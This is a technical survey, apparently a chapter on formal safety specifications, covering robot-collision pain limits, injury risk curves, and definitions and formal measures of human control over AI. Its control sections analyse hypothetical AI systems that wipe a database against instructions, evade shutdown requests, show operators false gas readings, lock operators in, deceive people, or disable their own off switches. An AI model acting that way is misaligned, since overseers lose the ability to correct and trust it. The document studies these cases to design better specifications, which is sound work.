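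The pressure columns differ widely. Behrens and Pliske do not believe that the Mainz limits represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they recommend that standards adopt their own figures. They tested only eleven people, against a hundred in Mainz, but Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 points and got results closer to the Fraunhofer ones. The forces recorded in Mainz and Magdeburg differ much less than the pressures do, which suggests that the volunteers felt pain at similar loads and that the difference arose in converting sensor readings to peak pressure. The pressure film did not cover the whole plunger, so both teams had to estimate the missing values, and the Fraunhofer team ran out of money before it could check its estimates with a computer model. The grounding of the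 pressure variable is still uncertain, even though the harm has a physical cause and both laboratories used the same instrument.

Each limit is the third quartile of the measured thresholds, as in ISO/TS 15066 and later studies that followed it. Three-quarters of the thresholds lie below the limit, so a contact exactly at the limit would hurt about three people in four, even though the rule forbids contact beyond the onset of pain. Thresholds also vary widely between individuals. For blunt clamping on the forehead, recorded thresholds ranged from 2.8 to 294 newtons.

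The limits mainly provide a margin against injury. Behrens and colleagues report early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that causes first pain, and none of their 112 volunteers was injured. In the terms used earlier for proxies, staying below the pain limit is meant to be sufficient for being uninjured. The evidence for this is weaker than for the pain thresholds. Behrens and Elkmann's pilot study of injury tested only the arm and hand, in groups of 14, 4 and 3 people, and found that visual examination misses injuries that magnetic resonance imaging is better at detecting.

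In a 2024 trial, Han and colleagues tried to reproduce a real collision more closely. They struck the upper arms and thighs of 37 male volunteers aged 19 to 32, leaving the limbs unstrapped so that they could move back as they would in a factory. A wedge with an edge radius of 5 millimetres caused pain at lower forces than a cylinder with a radius of 40 millimetres. The resulting limits were higher than the Fraunhofer ones and lower than the standard's. Two of the 148 tests left reddened skin, and none left a bruise. The team doubts that one force limit for each body part can cover robots of different shapes.

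Lucas and colleagues found a further reason for doubt when they pressed aluminium squares with sides of 7, 14 and 24 millimetres against six points on the arms of 11 men. Near the elbow, pain began on average at 20 newtons with the smallest square, 64 with the middle one and 32 with the largest. The drop from 64 to 32 conflicts with the two-part rule above, under which a larger contact area can never have a lower limit than a smaller one. The study was small and the experimenter raised the force by hand, but the middle square gave the highest threshold at all six points. Mainz and Magdeburg used the same size in their semi-sharp tests, so they may have found higher thresholds than other contact sizes would give.

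### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller sets its speed and not the force of a collision that has yet to happen. To turn one into the other, engineers treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. Let *m*_H be the mass of the body part, *m*_R the effective mass of the robot (how heavy it feels at the point of contact), *k* the stiffness of the body part and *v* the speed at which the two approach each other. Some of the kinetic energy remains in their common motion after contact. Only the energy of their relative motion compresses the spring:

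½ μ*v*², where μ = *m*_H *m*_R / (*m*_H + *m*_R)

The quantity μ is the *reduced mass*. A spring compressed by a distance *x* pushes back with force *F* = *kx* and stores energy ½ *kx*², which equals *F*²/2*k*. At the moment of greatest compression the two energies are equal:

½ μ*v*² = *F*²/2*k*, so *v* = *F* / √(μ*k*)

Suppose engineers start from a clamping limit of 140 newtons for the chest and double it to 280 for impacts. Suppose also that the chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 newtons per metre) and an effective mass of 40 kilograms, and that the robot has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. The reduced mass is then 400/50 = 8 kilograms. The highest permissible speed is 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres a second, and an impact at that speed compresses the chest by about 11 millimetres. The safety specification becomes "always (if the robot can strike somebody's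 chest then its speed is at most 0.63 m/s)", which a verifier can check without further reference to pain.

The result can be no more accurate than its inputs. Speed is proportional to the force limit, so the 110 newtons that Behrens and Pliske propose for an impact on the breastbone would reduce the speed to 0.25 metres a second. The highest threshold recorded for any volunteer at that point in their tests was 240 newtons, which is below 280.

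Stiffness has a weaker effect because the peak force is proportional to its square root. If the chest is 25 per cent stiffer than assumed, the peak force is 12 per cent higher. The stiffness values in ISO/TS 15066 come from the same literature survey as the provisional force limits, and nobody had verified them either, according to *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021). The stiffness values also determine the springs in the instruments that measure a robot's impact. Behrens and Zimmermann warn that replacing the limits while keeping the old stiffness values would make these tests give wrong results and possibly put workers' health at risk.

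The spring is a simplification, since real tissue stiffens and absorbs energy as it compresses. Behrens and colleagues acknowledge this when they use a similar model to plan their impact tests. The formula also assumes that the worker can recoil. If the worker is standing against a wall, the chest cannot move away and the robot may keep pressing after the impact. The condition "speed at most 0.63 m/s" can hold whether or not the worker can recoil, so the world model needs a variable for what is behind the worker.

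### From a measurement to a probability

A limit divides contacts into permitted and forbidden ones. A *risk curve* gives more information: for each value of a measurement, it gives the probability that a specified harm occurs. Behrens and colleagues fitted such a curve for each body point. If *y* is the force or pressure and *x* is the proportion of men in the workforce, the share of people who feel pain is:

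*P*(*y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln *y* − β₀ − β₁*x*)/α))

Here β₀ sets where the curve rises, β₁ shifts it for men, and α sets how gradual the rise is. For a blunt impact on the breastbone, the fitted values are β₀ = 4.02, β₁ = 0.55 and α = 0.29. The curve predicts pain for 41 per cent of women and 9 per cent of men at 50 newtons, and for 91 per cent of women and 61 per cent of men at 110 newtons. Similar differences between women and men appeared at most points on the trunk, arms and legs, but not on the head or fingertips.

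The proposed limits assume that 70 per cent of workers are men, so they give women less protection than men. Setting limits to protect the most sensitive people would require robots to move much more slowly. To keep 95 per cent of women free of pain at the breastbone, the curve gives a limit of about 24 newtons, and the robot in the example above would have to slow to 5 centimetres a second. This estimate is rough, since only ten women and ten men took part in the impact tests at this point on the body.

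Risk curves fit well into the framework of guaranteed safe AI because a specification may set a maximum probability of harm. The world model gives the probability of each contact force, and the curve gives the probability of harm at that force. The overall probability of harm is the sum of the products of these two probabilities over all forces.

Car makers have used risk curves for much longer, and for worse harms than first pain. They grade injuries by the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which ranks each injury by its threat to life, from 1 (minor) through 3 (serious) to 6 (maximal). Doctors have revised the scale several times. To build a curve, researchers collect data on impacts for which they know the measured severity and the resulting injury. They then fit the probability of, for example, a head injury of grade 3 or higher as a function of severity.

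The best-known measurement for the head is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC). Let *a*(*t*) be the acceleration of the centre of a crash-test dummy's head, in multiples of gravity (*g*), and let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the start and end of a time window, in seconds:

HIC = max over *t*₁, *t*₂ of (*t*₂ − *t*₁) · [ (1/(*t*₂ − *t*₁)) ∫ *a*(*t*) d*t* ]^2.5

The square brackets contain the average acceleration during the window from *t*₁ to *t*₂. The final score is the highest for any window. The American regulation on frontal crashes limits the window to 15 milliseconds and the score to 700 for an adult dummy of average male size. A steady 60 *g* for 15 milliseconds scores 60^2.5 × 0.015, or about 418, which passes, while a steady 80 *g* for the same time scores about 859 and fails. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by more than five.

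The criterion uses only linear acceleration and leaves out rotation. A glancing blow can spin the head and stretch brain tissue while the centre of the head accelerates only moderately. Such a crash can score well below 700 and still cause a brain injury. Researchers at the American road-safety agency proposed the Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC) in response. It takes the peak rotation speed of the head about each of three axes, ω_x, ω_y and ω_z, and divides each by a critical value *c* for that axis:

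BrIC = √[ (ω_x/*c*_x)² + (ω_y/*c*_y)² + (ω_z/*c*_z)² ]

Two crashes with the same linear acceleration but different rotation always receive the same HIC score. Changing the limit of 700 could not have fixed this, because the model lacked variables for rotation. BrIC includes rotation but leaves out linear acceleration, so it complements HIC rather than replacing it.

### Conditions that made measurement possible

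Three conditions made the pain limits possible. The first is a single physical pathway, in which a robot's arm pushes on tissue with a force that a load cell can measure. The second is human subjects who could safely feel the onset of pain. The third is an agreed stopping point, which matters as much as the biology. Han and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, asked 40 men to report both the onset of pain and the most pain they could bear. Across 29 body parts, average forces ranged from 24 to 107 newtons for onset and from 90 to 430 newtons for the bearable maximum. A committee that set its limits at the bearable maximum would let robots push several times as hard, based on equally good measurements.

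One condition fails for the neck, which nobody could test safely. Behrens and Pliske estimated its limit for a blunt impact from the jaw muscle, at 80 newtons. The 2022 study instead scaled up the temple's limit, which gives about 108 newtons. Both choices are defensible, and the volunteers' data cannot show which limit is right. The same problem arises for anyone unlike the volunteers, who were healthy and of working age. A robot that lifts frail patients in a care home would need different limits, but frail patients are poor candidates for experiments that continue until they feel pain.

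A psychological harm can be subjective and still meet these conditions. Pain is subjective too, and IFA describes the threshold as something a person perceives and evaluates in the brain. Pressing a button worked because the experimenters could raise one quantity, force, in small steps, the volunteer felt the effect at once, and the effect stopped when the force did. Researchers could meet these conditions for some psychological effects, such as discomfort at how close a robot comes. They could not do so for humiliation by a chatbot, because the effect of a remark depends on its meaning and on what came before, and there is no scale for remarks comparable to newtons for force. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is even harder to measure this way, because it may develop over months without the person noticing any onset.

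Delayed harms may have a clear physical pathway but give researchers no clear point at which to stop a test. A subject cannot tell when a cancer begins, and no ethics committee would let researchers raise a dose until one did. Researchers must instead rely on animals, records of past exposure, or early signs in the body, each of which adds an assumption about how the evidence relates to the harm. The contact limits come from short series of tests, so they too give no direct evidence about some delayed harms, such as those to a worker whom a robot bumps lightly thousands of times over ten years, always within the limit.

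For social harms, such as a loss of trust in elections or the decline of a profession, all three conditions fail. The effects depend on many people's decisions, researchers cannot expose one society to increasing doses while holding everything else fixed, and people disagree about the baseline from which to count a loss. Surveys and economic statistics can still supply variables for a world model, so a specification could, for example, forbid unemployment in a region from rising above some figure. But no volunteer could say "stop" to mark that limit, and the people who set it would have to defend it as a political choice.

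## Human control and loss of control as conditions on model state

No instrument measures human control over an AI system the way a load cell measures contact force, so a specification that forbids loss of control has to start from a definition in words. Each of the available definitions requires different variables in the world model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies emergencies by which of those two conditions holds. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and it covers people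 who passively cede control as well as AI systems that actively undermine it. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not mention recovery.

The choice of definition changes which events count as loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describe a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. This fits the European definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report also required that there be no clear path to regaining control. Regaining control was simple in this case, so that definition excludes it, as does the 2026 wording.

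Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of one definition. *Deviation* causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and *strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. The two axes are severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The team extracted 40 scenarios from 130 works, and 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from an American national risk assessment.

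The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none of them is a deviation. Because the team used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, the graph cannot show an event that is mild but permanent. A slow, irreversible loss of influence might be such an event, and the team left out human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. On this view, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance if AI disrupts the food supply.

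| Definition | What the world model has to represent |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Whether anyone controls each AI system, and the cost of regaining control |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Whether anyone controls each AI system, and whether a clear path back exists |
| European code of practice | Commands to direct, modify or shut down a model, and how reliably each takes effect |
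| Stix and colleagues | The people affected, how badly, and how hard the harm is to interrupt |
| Chin and colleagues | The goals of each person or group, whether they can change them, and how reliably they reach them |

Engineers could add a variable called "under control" and write "always under control", but nobody could check that formula against the world without a designation for the variable. Researchers have proposed several conditions that could replace the variable.

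### Stop commands and strategies

Suppose the workshop gets a stop button that switches off the ventilation controller. Let *b* be true when somebody presses the button, and let *off* be true when the controller is off. A simple condition for control is:

always (if *b* then *off* within *t* steps)

This formula is easy to verify, but it holds on every trajectory where nobody presses the button, so a controller can satisfy it by locking the operator out of the room that contains the button.

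Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed for systems with several decision-makers, can express the missing ability. The formula ⟨⟨*H*⟩⟩ *P* means that the people in group *H* have a strategy that makes *P* true whatever everyone else does. A strategy is a rule that gives their next action in every situation. The specification becomes:

always ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ (*off* within *t* steps)

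The locked door now violates the specification, because the operator has no action that reaches the button. The formula is also false if the controller could cut the button's wire, even if it never would. Engineers can replace "whatever the controller does" with the particular policy they have verified. The formula may then be true, but the guarantee depends on that policy being the one that runs.

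In the standard logic, an operator can have a winning strategy without knowing what it is. Suppose the controller shuts down when the operator types a four-digit code, and locks the keypad after three wrong attempts. One of the 10,000 codes works, so a winning strategy exists, but an operator who does not know the code has a 3 in 10,000 chance of stopping the controller. Versions of the logic for incomplete information fix this by requiring a strategy to use the same action in all situations that the operator cannot tell apart. Whether a strategy exists also depends on the model's level of detail, since a coarse model may include actions that real people cannot take.

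### Empowerment and the manual override

*Empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, gives a number instead of a yes or no. It treats the world as a communication channel, in which a person sends an action *A* and the world returns a later state *S*′. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*′) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel, the highest mutual information that any distribution *p*(*a*) over actions can achieve:

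*E* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′), where *I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*)

*H*(*S*′) is the uncertainty about the later state, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

Suppose the operator has an override lever with two positions, open and shut, and *S*′ is the position of the vent a minute later. In the cases below where the lever has any effect, capacity is highest when the operator uses each position half the time, which makes *H*(*S*′) equal to 1 bit.

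- If the vent always follows the lever, nothing remains uncertain and empowerment is 1 bit.
- If the controller ignores the lever and keeps the vent shut, *S*′ never varies and empowerment is 0.
- If the vent does the opposite 10 per cent of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. Empowerment is about 0.53 bits.
- If the vent always does the opposite, the lever still determines its position and empowerment is 1 bit again.
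- If the vent follows the lever but the controller shows the operator false gas readings, empowerment is still 1 bit.

In the last case, an operator who reads 5 ppm when the true level is 200 ppm leaves the vent shut. Hazard analysts distinguish this failure from a broken lever. The questions in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) distinguish between an unsafe action caused by incorrect feedback and a correct action that is never properly carried out. Empowerment depends only on the link from lever to vent, so engineers could also measure the link from gas to vent. If the gas is high half the time and the operator opens the vent exactly when the display reads "high", an accurate display gives 1 bit of mutual information between gas and vent, while a display stuck at "low" gives 0.

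Empowerment also does not weight distinguishable outcomes by importance. A dial that sets a decorative lamp to any of 1,024 colours provides 10 bits of empowerment, ten times as much as the override that the workers' lives may depend on.

### POWER

Alexander Turner and colleagues defined POWER to study whether AI systems would tend to seek power, but the formula can be applied to people too. It averages the best result that somebody could achieve from a state *s* over a distribution 𝒟 of possible reward functions *R*:

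POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E over *R* from 𝒟 of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the highest expected sum of rewards from *s* onwards for the reward function *R*, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the person can no longer change. The factor in front converts the remaining sum into an average reward per step.

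Suppose the operator sets the vent once and it stays there, and that the rewards for "open" and "shut" are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. With a working lever, the operator gets the larger number, which averages 2/3. With a dead lever, the average is 1/2. If the vent does the opposite 10 per cent of the time, POWER is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63. This error removes a fifth of the advantage a working lever has over a dead one, but almost half of the operator's empowerment.

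The false gas readings do not change POWER, because *V*\* is the value the person would get by choosing the best action with full knowledge of the state. POWER also depends on 𝒟. If the designers of 𝒟 give weight to rewards that nobody would care about, such as a reward for the colour of the lamp, those rewards affect POWER too.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include the person's judgement in the model. Their *shutdown problem* is a causal model with five variables in sequence:

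- *D*₁, the AI system's first decision;
- *H*, the human's request, where *H* = 0 is a request to shut down;
- *D*₂, the system's response to the request;
- *S*, the result, where *S* = 0 means that the system and any agents it has created have shut down;
- *U*, the human's utility, where 0 is a neutral level.

The running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend with it. At *D*₁ it can steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop. At *D*₂ it can respond to such a request by opening a new chat window. The variable *S* is separate from *D*₂ because a system may be unable to shut down, for example if it has created other agents that keep running.

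A system is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the request is set from outside, so the system has to comply even with requests that this person would never make.
- Vigilance: with probability 1, the human requests shutdown whenever E[*U* | *x*] < E[*U* after shutdown | *x*], where *x* is what the human observes.
- Caution: E[*U* after shutdown] ≥ 0.

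Carey and Everitt prove that such a system gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever continuing is worse than stopping, and an obedient system complies, so the result is on average at least as good as always shutting down. The caution condition means that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0. Suppose the controller is worth 4 on half of all days and −10 on the rest, when the heater leaks badly, and that shutting down is always worth 0. The controller averages −3 if it runs every day, but 2 if the operator can see the leaks and stops it on bad days.

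An AI system could also shut down whenever the human would benefit, without waiting for a request. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment* and show why it gives people less control. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates the user, works out whether the user would benefit from the conversation, and then does the opposite of the manipulated request. It shuts down when it should, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, it would give an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. A system that is obedient and ensures vigilance stays at least as good as shutdown under every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant.

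Vigilance and caution are hard to put into a specification because both refer to the person's true utility function. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, developers who had that function could build a system to maximise it. They suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the human (for vigilance) and penalties for large or irreversible effects (for caution). "Shutdown" also needs a definition, since abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous.

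### A measure of long-term human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count how many goals a person can reach in practice. A goal *g* is a set of states, and *V*(*g*) is the probability that the person reaches it when pursuing it. A person's power, in bits, is:

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ, with the sum over all possible goals

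An exponent ζ above 1 gives more credit for reliable outcomes, and the experiment below uses 2. The probability *V*(*g*) allows for the person's mistakes, habits and beliefs about other people. It is calculated on the assumption that the person plans for the worst action that the AI system has not committed to avoiding.

With the two goals "open" and "shut", a labelled lever that always works gives a power of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A dead lever with the vent always shut gives log₂ 1, or 0. If the vent does the opposite of what the label says 10 per cent of the time, power is log₂(2 × 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits. If the person does not know which position does what, each goal succeeds half the time and power is log₂(2 × 0.5²), or −1 bit, although empowerment would still be 1 bit.

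The false gas readings now matter, but only if the list of goals mentions gas. Suppose the two goals are "vent open exactly when the gas is high" and "vent shut exactly when the gas is high", and that the gas is high half the time. An accurate display then gives 1 bit, and a stuck display gives −1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham intend the measure as an AI system's objective and not only as a constraint. The system's reward at each moment is −(Σ 2^(−*W*))^η, with the sum over all people and η slightly above 1. Taking away somebody's last two-way choice (from 1 bit to 0) therefore lowers the reward by more than the system could raise it by giving any amount of extra power to another person who already has at least 1 bit. The system maximises the long-term total only approximately, because Heitzig and Potham expect full optimisation to exploit any aspect of power that the formula leaves out.

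The objective was tested in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human. A locked door blocked the human's way to a goal square. The robot did not know which square was the goal, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour even when the robot does not know the person's goal. The result is only weak evidence about real people, since the human was simulated and there were no conflicting interests.

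### Boundaries

David Dalrymple, who also publishes as davidad, has proposed a specification that would forbid AI systems to intrude on the *boundaries* of people and groups, rather than measure what people can achieve. A person's boundary might include their skin and senses, and a company's might include its locks and passwords.

Andrew Critch has worked on a formal version based on Markov blankets, a concept from statistics. In simplified form, let *N* be the inside of a person, *B* the boundary and *X* everything outside. The boundary is intact at time *t* if:

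*I*(*N* at *t* + 1; *X* at *t* | *N* and *B* at *t*) = 0

Once the inside and the boundary are known, knowing the outside doesn't help predict what happens inside next. Influence can therefore reach the inside only through the boundary. But if the lungs are part of the boundary, this condition can hold while carbon monoxide poisons the worker. The specification therefore also needs rules about what may pass through the boundary, such as exposure limits for gases. Rules for speech would have to distinguish information and persuasion from manipulation, which raises the same difficulty as defining harmful advice.

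### Four hard cases

The following cases test each condition:

- *Unused button.* On the controller's advice, the owner has bricked up the wall grilles that kept the air safe without it. The stop button works, but nobody has reason to press it because the gas would then build up.
- *Misled operator.* The button and lever work, but the gas display always reads "low".
- *Slow dependence.* After years of automation, nobody in the workshop knows how to ventilate it by hand.
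- *Restriction.* The controller locks the operator in during shifts, so that somebody is always within reach of the button.

| Condition | Unused button | Misled operator | Slow dependence | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop within *t* steps | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Strategy for shutdown | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Empowerment over the vent | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can rise |
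| POWER over the vent | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can rise |
| Shutdown instructability | Fails if shutdown is worse than neutral | Fails only if the operator should have stopped the system on the information available | Fails only once shutdown is worse than neutral | Can hold |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure | Little change | Falls if the goals mention gas | Little change while the controller works | Can rise |
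| Boundaries | Holds | Depends on the rule for deception | Holds | Fails |

Carey and Everitt added caution because an AI system could otherwise make itself indispensable, leaving even a vigilant person with no reason to use the shutdown button. The test compares the outcome of shutdown with a neutral level, so its result depends on where the specification sets zero. If zero is the air quality before the controller was installed, bricking up the grilles violates caution, because shutdown would then leave the air worse than it was. Shutdown could leave people in the workshop with headaches and still pass if zero only means that nobody dies.

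A misled operator can satisfy Carey and Everitt's formal definition of vigilance, because it judges the shutdown request by the average outcome given what the operator sees. The definition is therefore weaker than their claim that a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. Suppose the controller is worth 1 on 99 days out of 100 and −50 on the remaining day, when the heater leaks. With the display stuck at "low", continuing is worth 0.49 on average and shutting down is worth 0, so an operator who never presses the button counts as vigilant, although an accurate display would have prevented the disaster. If leaks came on one day in 20, the average would be −1.55, and failing to press the button would violate vigilance.

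Carey and Everitt concede that their conditions permit other kinds of manipulation if the system does enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. They defend a behavioural definition because people can test it without access to the system's internals, whereas a ban on *attempts* to manipulate would need a formal account of intent.

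Heitzig and Potham's objective can reward deception. In one of their examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both have correct beliefs about the other, one reaches their goal with certainty and the other with probability 1/3. If the AI system makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate and each succeeds with probability 3/4. The objective scores the second case higher. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the deception increases total power, but they suggest a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour.

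**Slow dependence.** Some evidence supports the loss of skill that this case assumes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower three months after AI support was introduced. It also cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Research on these effects is at an early stage, and it is unclear which of them last.

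Measures of what people can achieve *with* the AI system do not show this loss. Suppose the operator can reach eight goals with the controller's help, but the number reachable without it has fallen from four to one. Heitzig and Potham's measure is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, before and after the fall. They suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start to act randomly or even against human power. In a simpler version, the controller stops working with probability 0.1. Power is then log₂(4 + 4 × 0.9²), about 2.86 bits, before the loss of skill and log₂(1 + 7 × 0.9²), about 2.74 bits, after it. This difference is small enough that an optimiser could easily accept it in exchange for some other gain. At a failure probability of 0.5, the difference would be about 0.86 bits.

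A more direct approach is to give the world model a variable for what people can do unaided, and to test that ability. Some researchers have proposed "reliance drills", in which organisations check whether staff depend too heavily on AI. In the workshop, staff could regularly ventilate the room with the controller off, and the specification could require a recent successful drill.

A system can satisfy the strategy formula by restricting the operator. The formula is false when the operator goes out for lunch, because nobody can then reach the button in time, and locking the door to keep the operator inside makes it true. Locking the door also raises empowerment over the vent, for the same reason. Adding the operator's location to the state would capture the lost freedom to leave, but designers would have to anticipate each such freedom. Conditions proposed by Carey and Everitt also allow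 restrictions if the loss they cause is small enough. They also note that a system might manipulate somebody into being vigilant.

Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person an extra option, but taking it ends all the others. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a person who can otherwise reach 100 goals, the robot hands over the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below roughly one in a million. Many people would approve of that restriction, but the same reasoning can lead the robot to disable its own off switches. In another example, the person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help, and the robot expects the person to press each available button with 1 per cent probability per step. The robot generally enables a pause button but not a button that would destroy it. If the person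 could reach only about one goal without the robot, it disables both.

People move towards that threshold as they gradually come to depend on the robot. An operator who can ventilate the room by hand keeps the pause button as a usable option, but could lose that option after forgetting how to do this. A boundary rule could forbid the robot to disable the button, provided that the rule lists the button as part of the operator's boundary.

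## Units, types and terms with mismatched meanings

Every condition so far, from the gas limit to the stop button, depends on each symbol having the same meaning in the specification and the world model. The verifier does not check this. The rules of proof apply to *c* in the same way whatever it stands for, so a valid proof can combine a limit in one unit with a model that uses another.

The world model contains a quantity *c*_M, and the specification's author had in mind a quantity *c*_S. The verifier proves a statement about *c*_M, but the author wanted one about *c*_S, and deriving the second from the first requires a premise that relates the two quantities. Teams that use the single letter *c* for both have assumed that *c*_S = *c*_M without writing it down. Under Jackson's entailment rule, this premise belongs in the domain knowledge, where somebody could check it.

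The assumption can be false in four ways:

| Mismatch | Example in the workshop | Actual relation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The limit is in milligrams per cubic metre and the model uses ppm | *c*_S is about 1.15 times *c*_M at 25 °C |
| Reference frame or zero point | The engineers set the sensor's zero in air that already contained 8 ppm | The true level is the reading plus 8 |
| Data type and range | The model's *c* can be any number, but the sensor's register counts from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0 | The two agree only up to 255 ppm |
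| Meaning | The limit is for carbon monoxide and the readings come from a carbon dioxide sensor | No formula gives one from the other |

Once engineers notice a wrong unit or zero point, they can correct the numbers by arithmetic. A range mismatch is harder to correct because it destroys information. The heat-saving controller described earlier let the gas reach about 277 ppm, which this register would show as 21, and engineers could not work out the true level from that reading alone. Correcting a mismatch of meaning requires a different measurement.

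### A limit copied in the wrong unit

At 25 °C and normal atmospheric pressure, one mole of any gas fills about 24.45 litres, and a mole of carbon monoxide has a mass of 28 grams. A cubic metre of air at 1 ppm contains one millilitre of the gas, or about 1.15 milligrams. The workshop's limit of 35 ppm is therefore about 40 milligrams per cubic metre.

If an engineer copies "40" from a table in milligrams into a specification whose *c* is in ppm, the formula becomes "always (if *o* then *c* ≤ 40)", which allows about 14 per cent too much gas. The controller that opens the vent at 20 ppm satisfies both this formula and the correct one, so the mistake does no harm in that case. But another controller could save heat by waiting until 30 ppm to open the vent. The gas rises by at most 10 ppm in the minute before the next reading, so it stays at or below 40, and the verifier returns exactly 1. With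 the correct limit, the verifier would reject this controller.

The opposite mistake, reading "35 ppm" as 35 milligrams per cubic metre, would make the limit about 13 per cent too strict. It would waste some heat without exposing anyone to more gas.

The conversion factor between these two units depends on the temperature and pressure of the air, and the workshop model has no variables for either. At 0 °C a mole of gas fills only 22.4 litres, so 40 milligrams per cubic metre corresponds to 32 ppm instead of 35.

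### Types that carry units

A *type* in a programming language is a label that determines which operations a value can take part in. Compilers use types to reject mistakes such as adding a number to a person's name. Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, studies type systems that also check units. Write *x* : num(*u*) for "*x* is a number measured in the unit *u*". The main typing rules are:

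- If *x* : num(*u*) and *y* : num(*u*), then *x* + *y* : num(*u*), and the program may compare *x* with *y*.
- If *x* : num(*u*) and *y* : num(*w*), then *xy* : num(*u* · *w*).

A type system for units has no rule that allows a program to add or compare numbers in different units. Kennedy proved in a dissertation that a program that passes the type checks cannot produce a dimension error when it runs, and in a 1997 paper that changing the units does not change the program's behaviour. A function's type can therefore show how the function scales. If a function *f* turns num(*u*) into num(*u*²) for every unit *u*, then *f*(*kx*) = *k*²*f*(*x*) for every positive *k*. Squaring a number has this property, but squaring it and adding 1 does not.

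In the workshop, whether a checker catches the wrong limit depends on what the engineers declare:

- If *c* and 40 are both plain numbers, the checker accepts "*c* ≤ 40".
- If *c* is in ppm and 40 is in milligrams per cubic metre, the checker rejects it.
- If *c* is in ppm and the engineer mislabels the 40 as ppm too, the checker accepts it.

In the last case the two labels agree but one is false, so checking the original table is the only way to find the mistake.

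A checker that tracks only *dimensions*, which are kinds of quantity such as length, mass or time, can miss a mismatch in units. A concentration in parts per million (ppm) is a ratio of two volumes, so it has no dimension, and the checker treats it as a plain number. If the sensor instead reports the gas as a fraction of the air, 300 ppm appears as 0.0003, and the condition "*c* ≤ 35" holds even in pure carbon monoxide, where the fraction is 1. Angles have the same problem, because an angle is a ratio of two lengths whether the program measures it in degrees or radians. Engineers can avoid this by declaring ppm, degrees and radians as separate units.

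### Mars Climate Orbiter

A unit mismatch led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, an American weather satellite, on 23 September 1999. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pressing on its asymmetrical solar array made the wheels build up momentum, which it had to remove by regularly firing small thrusters. Each firing also changed its course slightly, so the navigators needed to know the firing's impulse, which is force multiplied by time.

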